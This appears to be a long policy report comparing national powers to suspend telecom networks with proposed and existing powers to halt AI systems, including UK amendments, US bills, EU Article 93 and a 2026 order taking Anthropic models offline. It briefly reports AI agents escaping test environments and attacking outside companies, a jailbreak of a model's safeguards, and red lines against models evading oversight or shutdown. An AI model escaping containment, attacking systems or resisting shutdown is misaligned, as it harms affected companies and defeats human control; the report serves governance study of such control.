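Part 3A of the SOCI Act, which Parliament added in 2021, contains separate emergency powers. An official handbook, *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022), sets out the steps. The minister must first authorise action. The head of the department can then direct a company to hand over information or take a specified action, which could presumably include disconnecting part of its own system. If the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, the government's signals-intelligence agency can access the company's computers and respond itself. This intervention also needs the agreement of the Prime Minister and the defence minister.

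In 2024 the government proposed extending Part 3A from cyber attacks to all serious incidents, though direct intervention would still be allowed only for cyber attacks, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)*. The amending Act became law that year.

The government must report any use of Part 3A to a parliamentary committee on intelligence. The committee's yearly tables, such as the Parliament of Australia's *Notifications and other reports provided to the Committee*, list the number of reports, so they are the first place to look for an official figure. The AICD (2026), which represents company directors, told the government in May that it understood the existing ministerial directions powers "have not been utilised to date". This is second-hand evidence, and it may not refer to Part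 3A, because the institute was responding to proposals about section 32, a broader power to order a company to act or refrain from acting when there is a risk to security.

Those proposals are the best direct evidence for the barriers explanation from any of the five countries. In March 2026 the Department of Home Affairs' *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) conceded that the conditions on section 32 "can make the power difficult to use", especially against urgent threats. The department blamed two of those conditions.

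One condition is the adverse security assessment that section 30EF requires, which must recommend specific action as well as advise on the threat. The department argued that ASIO is the right body to assess a threat but should not be the one to weigh it against the economic and commercial effects of acting. The other condition is that no existing federal or state regulatory system could deal with the risk. The department said this invites argument about process and gives companies acting in bad faith something to litigate over.

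British ministers have never made a similar admission about section 132. But the department that made this one was asking for more power, which gave it a reason to call its existing power unworkable. The AICD complained that, for most of the new powers, the department had not shown when the existing drafting had "materially constrained necessary action". That complaint would be answered by an example of a direction that officials wanted to give but could not.

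The *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) had already criticised the government's "weak enforcement posture" under the existing law. It recommended powers to intervene earlier and real penalties instead of lenient enforcement. Many of the people Slay consulted thought the Act too slow and reactive. Slay's criticism is about enforcement generally, but it suggests that loosening the legal test would not be enough to get officials to use the power.

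The government received 50 written submissions on its proposals, and opinion on section 32 was mixed. Some respondents regarded the two conditions as important safeguards. The Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* describes the resulting planned bill, under which the minister would need ASIO's advice instead of an adverse assessment, and would have to consider other regulatory systems without having to rule them out. The minister would still have to negotiate in good faith first. The department says this keeps the power a last resort.

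The proposals cover Part 3 of the Act, but section 30EF is in Part 2D. So unless the bill goes further, a minister who wants to stop a whole service will still need the kind of assessment that the department considers too slow for lesser orders. That may well be deliberate, since stopping a service does the most harm.

### Canada's new order-making powers

Canada lets us test what a government does without this kind of suspension power. In May 2022 ministers announced that telecoms companies would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by June 2024 and from 4G by the end of 2027. No law yet let them order this. The next month they introduced a bill that would, Bill C-26, but it lapsed when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. Openum's *Canada's Bill C-8* (2026) describes its successor, Bill C-8, as substantially similar.

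Bill C-8 passed the House of Commons on 26 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act (Bill C-8)*, 2026). It became law on 15 June, according to the official text (Department of Justice Canada, *An Act respecting cyber security, amending the Telecommunications Act*, 2026). Some accounts, including the law firm Dentons' *Canada's new cybersecurity framework* (Song and MacQuarrie, 2026), give 16 June, the day the government announced the new law. The changes to the Telecommunications Act took effect at once (Government of Canada, 2026). A companion law, which requires operators in finance, energy, transport and telecoms to protect their computer systems, will come into force in stages.

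Canada's cabinet and industry minister can now direct providers "to do anything, or refrain from doing anything" necessary to secure the telecoms system, according to openparliament.ca's summary of *An Act respecting cyber security, amending the Telecommunications Act*. Taken literally, that includes ordering a provider to stop operating. As first introduced, the bill also let the minister make a provider stop serving a named person, including another provider. A network that no other network will connect to is close to being shut down, even if its equipment is left running.

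The main limit is that an order must be necessary to secure the system, so a minister could plausibly cut off a provider that was spreading an attack to others, but not a city where people were rioting. The Commons added other safeguards. Mondaq's *Bill C-8 passes House of Commons following substantive amendments and Speaker's ruling* (2026) lists a duty on companies to dispose of personal information obtained under the new powers and a ministerial review within five years, but neither would do much to delay a bad order.

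No order under the new law is publicly known, but the law is less than four months old, so the absence of orders doesn't support any of the explanations. The four years before the law are better evidence. The large carriers had mostly chosen other 5G suppliers before ministers announced the Huawei ban, and the government felt able to set deadlines it could not yet enforce. As in Australia, much of the change came from the companies' own plans and the prospect of a law.

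In February 2022 Canada's government used the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988, to end blockades by protesters against Covid-19 rules. Banks froze protesters' accounts. The protesters had relied heavily on phones and social media to organise and raise money, but ministers are not known to have tried to cut off any network. Ministers may have judged that freezing accounts would work better, or they may never have discussed cutting off networks. A federal judge later ruled that the government had acted unreasonably in using the Act.

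### India's suspension rules

India has a detailed suspension law and uses it often. Until 2017, local officials mostly ordered suspensions under section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a colonial-era power to prevent public disorder that any district magistrate could use. That year, the government made rules under the Indian Telegraph Act 1885 specifically for suspensions.

Under the Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017*, normally only the Home Secretary of the national or a state government could order a suspension. In India a Home Secretary is a civil servant, not a politician as in Britain. In unavoidable circumstances a less senior official could sign, but the order lapsed unless the Home Secretary confirmed it within 24 hours. According to the copy published by CYRILLA, a database of laws on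 digital rights, every order had to give reasons and reach a review committee by the next working day.

SCC Online, a legal publisher, reported that new rules under the Telecommunications Act 2023 replaced these on 22 November 2024. Under the text on Legitquest, a legal database, the national or a state Home Secretary still signs each order. An official of at least Joint Secretary rank can still act in their place, subject to the 24-hour rule. According to Drishti IAS, a site for people preparing for civil-service exams, officials must publish each order with its reasons, area and duration, no order can last more than 15 days, and a committee must review each order within five days. The Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, chairs the national committee.

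The review is weaker than it sounds. *A Draft to Disconnect* (2024), by the Indian digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, objected that under the draft of these rules the committee could include officials from the same branch of government that had made the order, and would hear only from the authority behind it. The committee also has five days to meet, so it will often be judging an order that has already ended. Worldwide, 70.8 per cent of the shutdowns recorded in the Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* lasted a day or less.

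Even so, Indian law is stricter on paper than section 132, which sets no time limit and requires neither publication nor a review committee.

### How often India suspends networks

Access Now, one of two non-profit groups that compile the main international counts, works with a coalition of more than 366 organisations and draws on technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts. Its report on 2025, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries. India had 65, second to Myanmar's 95. India's shutdowns made up about a fifth of the world total and a third of the 195 in the Asia-Pacific region (Access Now, *One region, half the world's shutdowns*, 2026). Britain, Australia and Canada are not among the 52 countries. The United States is listed with one shutdown, but the report counts blocked platforms as well as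 suspended networks.

In its earlier reports, Access Now counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2022, 116 in 2023 and 84 in 2024. The 2025 figure of 65 was the lowest since 2017 but still the highest for any democracy, according to Vision IAS's *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* (2026), a digest of press coverage. The new rules were in force for a full year for the first time in 2025, which may have helped. However, ethnic violence in the state of Manipur had raised the 2023 total, so part of the fall may only reflect less violence.

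The Internet Society, which uses its own method, recorded 916 shutdowns in 61 countries between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half were in India, or roughly 60 a year. Both the Internet Society and Access Now can miss cases, and Access Now revises its old figures when it learns of more.

India has no official total to check them against, although shutdowns happen there more than once a week. In 2021 a parliamentary committee found that neither the telecoms department nor the home ministry kept records of the shutdowns that states ordered. Australia does publish an official count, which is zero.

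### The Anuradha Bhasin ruling

In August 2019 India's national government revoked the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off phones and the internet there. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown in the Supreme Court. On 10 January 2020 the judges ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that the constitution protects speech and trade conducted over the internet. Suspensions therefore had to be necessary and proportionate, and officials had to publish their orders so that people could challenge them. The court noted that the 2017 rules set no maximum duration, but it ruled out indefinite suspension. It did not restore the connection, and instead told the government to review its orders.

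The government has obeyed the ruling unevenly, complying best in the wording of the rules. Late in 2020 it limited each order to 15 days, and the 2024 rules made publication compulsory. But officials can still replace an expiring order with a new one. In Manipur in 2023, the state government kept mobile internet off for most of the time between May and December by issuing one short order after another.

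Compliance was worse in Kashmir itself. Slow mobile internet began to return within weeks of the judgment, but the government did not restore 4G across the territory until February 2021, 18 months after the blackout began. In early 2024 the Supreme Court was still telling the territory's administration to publish the results of its reviews.

The states have a poor record too. Human Rights Watch's 2023 study found that 18 states had shut down the internet at least once in the previous three years, and 11 of them had not published their orders as the court required. A lawyer can hardly show that an order was disproportionate without seeing its text. Judges have sometimes stepped in anyway. In March 2022 the Calcutta High Court suspended a West Bengal order that had cut off the internet during school exams.

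### What makes India different

Differences in legal wording do not explain why India suspends networks and Britain does not. India's 2023 Act allows a suspension in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety, among other grounds listed in *Rules for Temporary Suspension of Telecommunication Services*, by the Indian law firm Khaitan & Co. Britain's section 132 also covers public safety and does not require an emergency. Wording explains more in Australia and Canada, whose powers exist to protect the network or the country's security and would not cover most of the protests and exams for which Indian states suspend service.

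Who signs the order is a more promising explanation. In Britain, Australia and Canada, a national politician decides and would have to defend the decision in Parliament. In India a civil servant signs, and the politicians above him can present the order as an administrative matter. India's 28 state governments are also responsible for policing, so dozens of officials can suspend a network without asking anyone in Delhi. Each deals with local trouble that would never reach a British cabinet minister. The small shutdowns in London and San Francisco fit this explanation, since local police and transport officials ordered them.

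Local control cannot fully explain India's rate of shutdowns. Officials in every American state can use SOP 303, and there is no sign that they do so at anything like that rate. The federal check on each American request may be one reason for the difference, since an Indian state can act alone.

Routine is probably a better explanation of why Indian shutdowns continue than of why they began. Officials have old orders to copy, providers know who issues them, and a Home Secretary who orders a shutdown is doing what the last one did. In Britain, by contrast, nobody has an example to follow. But routine does not explain how the habit formed, and neither do the 2017 rules, which came later.

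Court enforcement explains less of the difference between the countries than might be expected. India's Supreme Court has set out limits on suspension orders, yet officials still issue them every week. No British court has had occasion to set such limits for section 132. British officials may be more afraid of losing in court, but that is a guess, because there has been no section 132 case to go by.

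The political risk of ordering a shutdown is the hardest factor to measure and may matter most. In September 2025 a fault at Optus, one of Australia's largest providers, blocked hundreds of emergency calls, was linked to several deaths and became a national scandal. In Canada, an outage at Rogers in July 2022 cut off millions of people, and the industry minister pressed the carriers to agree on a plan for helping one another. A minister in either country who ordered a shutdown would expect to be blamed for its effects. Indian voters suffer the same effects, but there is little sign that they have punished a state government for them. One reason may be that shutdowns in India have been found to fall mostly where the ruling party has less support.

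India also has more emergencies that could prompt a shutdown. Rosson and Anthonio list it among 14 countries with conflict-related shutdowns in 2025. These emergencies explain some of the gap, and they are a reason not to expect Britain to behave like India under the same rules. But they don't explain why India shuts down the internet to stop students cheating. Of the differences here, the most plausible cause is that a local civil servant can order a shutdown alone at little political risk, and that shutdowns then became routine, but five countries are too few to prove this.

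The table compares all five with the four explanations. An entry can fit an explanation when shutdowns are small but conflict with it when they are large.

| Country | Officials judged well | Barriers stopped them | Quieter means were enough | The unused power is still dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Fits in part: good reasons for leaving social media on in 2011, mostly given afterwards | Fits in part: police lacked the power in 2011. Missing: any case of a minister whom lawyers stopped | Fits for small shutdowns. Conflicts for large ones | Missing: no known attempt at misuse |
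| United States | Fits: officials turned down a radio takeover in 1941 and an AM shutdown in 1943 | Fits for wires. Conflicts for radio, where the President can proclaim the emergency himself | Fits for local shutdowns. Missing: how often officials use SOP 303 | Fits in part: secret orders drafted in advance, but no known misuse |
| Australia | Missing: no public record of a direction considered and rejected | Fits: the government calls a related power difficult to use, but names no case | Fits: advice and negotiation, with no directions in the two years counted | Missing: no known attempt at misuse |
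| Canada | Missing: the power is less than four months old | Fits before June 2026, when ministers had no such power | Fits: Huawei deadlines announced four years before the law | Missing: too early to judge |
| India | Conflicts: shutdowns to prevent cheating in exams | Conflicts on paper, where the safeguards are stricter than Britain's. Fits in practice, where one official can act alone | Conflicts: officials give formal orders routinely | Fits: ordinary wording, routine use and uneven obedience to the Supreme Court |

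## The powers to halt AI systems that exist or are proposed

At the start of December 2026, only the European Union had a power in force written specifically for taking AI models off the market. The European Commission had been able to use it since August. In Britain, an MP and a peer had each proposed a shutdown power. The government had refused, but was asking Parliament for other powers that might do part of the same job. Two bills were before the US Congress, and California had recommendations but no law.

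### Where an AI system can be stopped

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that runs on specialised chips in a data centre. People reach it over the internet through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software use the model. An AI agent also needs a harness, software that lets the model take actions such as running code.

An order could target any of these parts. In *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) compare a kill switch to the emergency systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become dangerous. They point out that the company able to stop an AI system at a given level may not be the one that built the system, and that both narrow and broad actions are possible at every level. The table uses their examples for chips,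 data centres and networks, and applies the same distinction between narrow and broad actions to the other parts.

| Layer | Narrow action | Broad action | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre | The data-centre operator or cloud company |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut the links between many addresses | Internet and network providers |
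| Model | Withdraw one version | Stop running every copy the developer controls | The developer, or a cloud company hosting the model |
| Harness | Remove one tool | Block the harness altogether | The company running the agent |
| User access | Close one account | Close the service to a country, or to everyone | The developer or the company selling the service |

Which layer to act on depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that filtering internet addresses or restricting the API could be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a test environment without its developer noticing might require several broader actions at once, by companies that don't normally work together. Whoever gives the order has to find out where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to end it is, who can carry that out and how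 to reach them. Someone then has to check that it worked.

Smith (2026) notes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no developer making general-purpose models. A British minister who wanted a model withdrawn would therefore usually have to deal with a company in the United States or China, but would have more power over data centres in Britain. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can do much at the model layer, because anyone may have a copy.

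### Alex Sobel's new clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and extends them to data centres. In 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, tabled a new clause, NC12, which he worked on with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation (UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

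Under NC12, as under section 132, a Secretary of State would have made the decision. But NC12 would not have created the power directly. It provided that regulations "may" give the minister last-resort powers, so a government that opposed them could have chosen not to make the regulations.

The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system, whether or not it was acting autonomously, caused or contributed to a compromise of the security or operation of a computer system that the Bill covers, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This trigger is much stricter than section 132's "any threat to public safety".

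If those conditions were met, the minister could order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that a data centre used or deployed. The clause defined "used or deployed" as available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to organisations providing essential services. A model still in training would not normally meet that definition and might not yet have compromised anything.

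That undercuts one claim made for the clause. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the clause would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. As worded, the clause would require more than such a belief. It mentions superintelligent AI only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to cover in six-monthly reports to Parliament. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* calls that passage a definition of superintelligence, but the passage describes a wider class of dangerous systems and gives superintelligence as an example.

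NC12 dealt with preparation in far more detail than section 132 does. It would have required regulations making data-centre operators install whatever equipment a shutdown required, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders, and hold regular emergency exercises. Breaking these rules would have been an offence, and the regulations could have let officials close an offending operator's premises or turn off its systems. Section 132 gives officials no such power. After a shutdown, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before it could reopen.

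The safeguards were mixed. Within seven days of a direction the minister would have had to lay a report before Parliament giving his reasons, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. But Parliament would not have had to approve the shutdown, and the clause set no date for it to end. An operator suspected of breaking the rules could ask the High Court to cancel or change the measures officials took against it, or to award compensation. That right did not expressly cover an operator that had obeyed a direction, which would probably have had to seek ordinary judicial review. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a planned shutdown, but the clause required only written notice of action already taken.

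Eleven MPs from the Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru benches, and one independent, supported it. The House of Commons never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records three votes on amendments, all on other subjects, when the Bill finished its Commons stages on 16 June 2026. By September Sobel was planning a separate AI Security Bill to stop the development of superintelligent AI, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

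### Proposals in the House of Lords

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar power when the Bill reached the Lords. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems. TechRadar reports that Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" and a democratically accountable way to stop a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure. He stressed that it would be a last resort. His trigger looks broader than Sobel's in one respect, since he wanted the government to act before the damage was done.

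The government rejected the amendment, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying the BBC's report). The Bill was then in Grand Committee, where the Lords can change a bill only if nobody objects, so the government's opposition was enough to keep the amendment out at that stage.

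Clement-Jones also backed an amendment by Beeban Kidron, an independent peer, that would have stopped some AI products before release. According to a list of amendments published by UK Parliament, the products would have needed approval from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, before going on sale in Britain. Companies whose AI products counted as "relevant digital services" under the existing cyber rules would have had to show that the products could not cross certain red lines, including evading human oversight or shutdown, copying themselves in ways that endangered data, and carrying out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure.

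That is closer to a licence than to an emergency power, because the product would stay off the market until someone approved it, and no minister would have to recognise a crisis and act. But the amendment contained no procedure for withdrawing a product already on sale, and proving that a model lacks a capability is very hard.

### The powers the government asked for

The government's own amendments would let ministers issue two kinds of direction that could apply to AI, although neither was written as a kill switch. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), dated 4 September, contains both. Either a Secretary of State or the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, could issue them. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the technology department that introduced the Bill no longer exists, which may be why the second minister was added.

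The first kind concerns suppliers. The minister could order an organisation to stop using another company's goods, services or facilities, or to remove, disable or modify them, if he considers that their use creates or could create a risk to national security and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The recipients would be regulated companies and others that carry on essential activities or supply them, once regulations had named them.

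A minister could presumably use this power to make every electricity company in the country stop using a particular AI model. The model would keep running for everyone else, and the developer would receive no order unless regulations named the developer too. The power resembles the Huawei directions, which also went to the customers of a supplier that ministers distrusted. It could work faster, however, because a ban on using something could apply as soon as the direction came into force, although the direction must allow a reasonable period for anything the recipient has to do.

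The safeguards also follow the Huawei model. The minister would have to consult the recipient and the supplier if practicable, unless this would harm national security, and could order both to keep the direction secret where necessary and proportionate. The minister would also have to publish a notice of each direction, omitting anything too sensitive, and report the number of directions to Parliament every year. If the final Act keeps the reporting duty, anyone will be able to check whether ministers have used the power, as they can in Australia but not for section 132 in Britain.

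The second kind, under clause 43 of the Bill, concerns risks to national security from an organisation's own systems. Since the Bill covers data centres, a minister might use clause 43 to tell an operator to isolate or switch off machines running an AI agent that was attacking other networks. The amendments do not mention this use. The minister would have to argue that a general power to direct an operator includes the most drastic direction. The Supreme Court's broad reading of section 5 in the VIP case would make that argument easier.

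Another of Clement-Jones's amendments would have let a company penalised for disobeying a direction appeal to a specialist tribunal on the merits. That is a fuller review than a provider now gets after a section 132 suspension. The company would not have had to pay the penalty until the tribunal decided, but the amendment did not suspend the direction itself.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 12 October the UK government said it would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), and a week later it tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further regulations and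 a consultation to follow.

Critics disagreed about how far the October amendment went. Smith wrote that it gave ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could come within the rules as a "critical supplier" just because an energy company used its model. Jack Miller, whose company sells AI security, thought the clause too weak. In *Cyber security*, an article for the radio station LBC, he wrote that it lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Neither critic describes a power to stop a model, so the amendment is best understood as a power to investigate, although the regulations could give "sanctions"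 a stronger meaning.

MPs debated the Bill again in late November. It does not seem to have become law by the start of December, when IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called it "upcoming".

### Two bills in the US Congress

The two American bills differ most on who would have the power to halt an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the House with a Republican co-sponsor, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order action. The AI Emergency Button Act would leave that power mainly with developers. Its sponsors are John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, in the Senate and Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, in the House.

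The Kennedy–Kean bill is therefore mostly a rule about how companies must build and run their systems. Requiring a company to be able to shut down its system doesn't give an official the power to order a shutdown. That matters most when the company and the government disagree about whether there is an emergency, or when the company has not noticed one. Lieu's bill is much closer to section 132, because a cabinet member would decide and a company would carry out the order.

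In these proposals, as Feldgoise and colleagues summarise them, the switch would be used once a harmful or unwanted incident was under way. It would interrupt an AI system's operation or restrict any activity contributing to the incident. This could be a much narrower step than shutting a data centre, such as cutting off an agent's internet access. A power that applied only during an incident would do little about a model that worried its testers but had not yet caused one.

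If the power were given to Homeland Security, which already runs SOP 303, the department would need contacts at AI developers and cloud companies like those it has at the mobile carriers, and a way to judge technical claims about a model's behaviour. A statutory order would avoid SOP 303's ambiguity about whether a company may refuse. The safeguards that would matter, such as an expiry date, prompt notice to Congress and a quick route to a judge, are missing from section 706 but were in Anna Eshoo's 2020 bill.

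Neither bill is known to have passed either chamber. In September, TechRadar described Lieu's bill as being at a very early stage, and on 12 November Feldgoise and colleagues still referred to proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

### California

On 18 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Recommendations followed on 18 November, but they do not give any official the power to stop an AI system. A governor cannot create a new power over private companies by executive order alone, so the legislature would have to pass a law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

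In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on halting AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. The developer would have decided when to halt a model. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to write down in advance the conditions under which they would do so. The shutdown would have covered training and use, including of modified versions, but only for copies the developer controlled. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut off a customer's training run.

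California's attorney general would have enforced SB 1047 mainly by suing developers that broke the rules and asking a judge to order them to act. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, a risk that section 132 does not mention. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but does not let the state shut anything down.

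If California now gives officials their own power to halt AI systems, the law it passed after the BART shutdown, generally requiring a court order to cut off communications service, could be a model for the safeguards.

### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform many kinds of task) to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

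The three requests have different triggers. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in Europe, such as a threat to public safety that could spread widely. The line about withdrawal includes no such requirement and is subject only to the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". The most drastic request therefore has the vaguest test, though the Commission would probably want to evaluate the model first anyway, because a court might have to review its decision.

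The power applies to models and to users' access to them, but not to data centres or chips. Under the Act's definitions, which are written for AI systems, a recall can include disabling a product that customers already have. The power covers only models on the European market, so a company could keep running a withdrawn model for customers in Texas. It also does not cover unreleased models that a developer is still testing. Companies already hold models back from particular countries. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU, and 7 per cent in Britain, compared with the United States. Closing a service to one region is therefore technically routine, but recalling published weights is close to impossible.

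Under the Act, the order is formally a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like the British fine for breaking a section 132 suspension, this fine punishes a company for continuing but does not physically stop it. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can skip this step in an emergency. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" first and accept binding promises in place of a withdrawal. A company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

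Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's main duties, so the Commission would find it harder to make a case against those models before then. No restriction or withdrawal under Article 93 is publicly known.

Italy's data-protection authority has stopped an AI service under privacy law. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, because it doubted that the company had a legal basis for training on personal data and found no check on users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users and reopened it about four weeks later after making changes. The authority was not responding to an emergency, but the effect on users was the same as a suspension. Britain's data-protection regulator can also ban a company from processing personal data.

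### Whether section 132 could already disconnect a data centre

No court or official is known to have considered whether a minister could use section 132 against an AI system. What follows is an interpretation of the statute's wording.

He probably could not use it to order an AI company to stop its service. The Communications Act covers networks, the services that carry signals over them, and supporting facilities. Like a newspaper website, a chatbot reaches its users over a network, but carrying signals is not its principal feature. A government lawyer could try to argue that a data centre is a facility, because the Act's definition includes things that make possible other services provided over a network. A judge might well answer that Parliament was thinking of masts, ducts and exchanges.

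Acting through the data centre's carriers looks much more promising. The minister could use the power to restrict a provider, rather than suspend it, and have Ofcom forbid each carrier to serve that one site. The AI company would not have to receive an order. If an AI agent in a data centre near Slough were attacking hospital computers, protecting the public from a threat to safety would be a natural ground for the order, and cutting the site's connections would end the part of the attack coming from there.

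Cutting off a data centre would be difficult in practice because large ones usually have lines from several carriers, and some cloud companies run their own fibre. Section 132 does not appear to be limited to public networks, so it should cover private fibre, but Ofcom would have to identify and notify everyone who provided a connection. If it missed one, the agent could remain connected. The same building may also hold the systems of banks, shops or the hospitals under attack, and those would go offline too.

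To show that this was necessary, the minister would have to explain why the operator could not switch off the machines involved. In most emergencies the operator could and would do so. The minister would have a stronger case if the operator refused, could not tell which machines were responsible, or could not be reached.

Disconnection also leaves the computers running. It would stop an agent from reaching the outside world, but it would not stop a training run that needed no connection, or affect copies of the agent in other countries. If an attack came from a data centre abroad, Ofcom would have to restrict thousands of British providers, which would be closer to blocking than to suspension.

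Section 706 is less useful to an American President for the same purpose, because it sets a stricter test for wires. Australia may have a more direct route, since the emergency powers in Part 3A of its SOCI Act cover data storage and processing companies. If the British Bill passes with clause 43, a minister will also be able to address the operator directly, and will have little reason to go through its carriers.

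## Would a power to halt AI go unused?

Suppose a law explicitly gave a minister the power to halt AI. The best argument that he would never use it is that an order would almost never be both justifiable and useful. In an emergency, he would have to act on a technical claim he could not check, against a service that hospitals and banks relied on, and over the objections of a company that knew the system better than he did. His lawyers would tell him to wait while the evidence was in dispute. By the time it was beyond dispute, the company would probably have stopped the system itself, or copies would be running in countries where his order had no force.

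The best argument that a power to halt AI would be used is that halting a model is a much smaller step than closing a network. A network shutdown cuts off everyone who depends on it. Taking one company's model offline leaves people free to use its rivals, and to complain about the decision by phone and on social media. The minister could also start with a milder step, such as closing an account. Occasions to use the power would also come more often. About four British emergencies since 2003 could plausibly have suited section 132, whereas Kelly reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all recently admitted that their AI agents had escaped test environments and breached outside companies.

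Voters might welcome a firm response too. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. In June 2026 the American government came close to using such a power when officials forced two of the world's most capable models offline under a law not written with AI models in mind.

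### Who took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public that month. It is the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against uses such as hacking. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an export control order, on national security grounds, to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users.

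The government ordered part of the shutdown, and the company decided on the rest. According to published accounts, the letter did not cover Americans. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Withdrawing the models altogether was the only safe way to obey in that time, though with a week the company might have kept verified American customers connected.

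Officials also say that they first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. By his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also reports an official's remark that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention such a request. In it, the company says that the government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models could do the same things.

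The evidence for the request therefore comes from only one side. The order is much better established, although the government has not published it (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an American official confirmed the order, which was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

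If Sacks is right, the sequence fits the explanation that formal powers go unused because officials have quieter means, but it also shows where that explanation fails. Police and transport officials usually got their way with phone companies because the companies had little reason to refuse a short local shutdown. An AI developer that thinks its product is safe, and earns money from it, has a strong reason to refuse. Officials who meet a refusal may then use whichever binding order is available.

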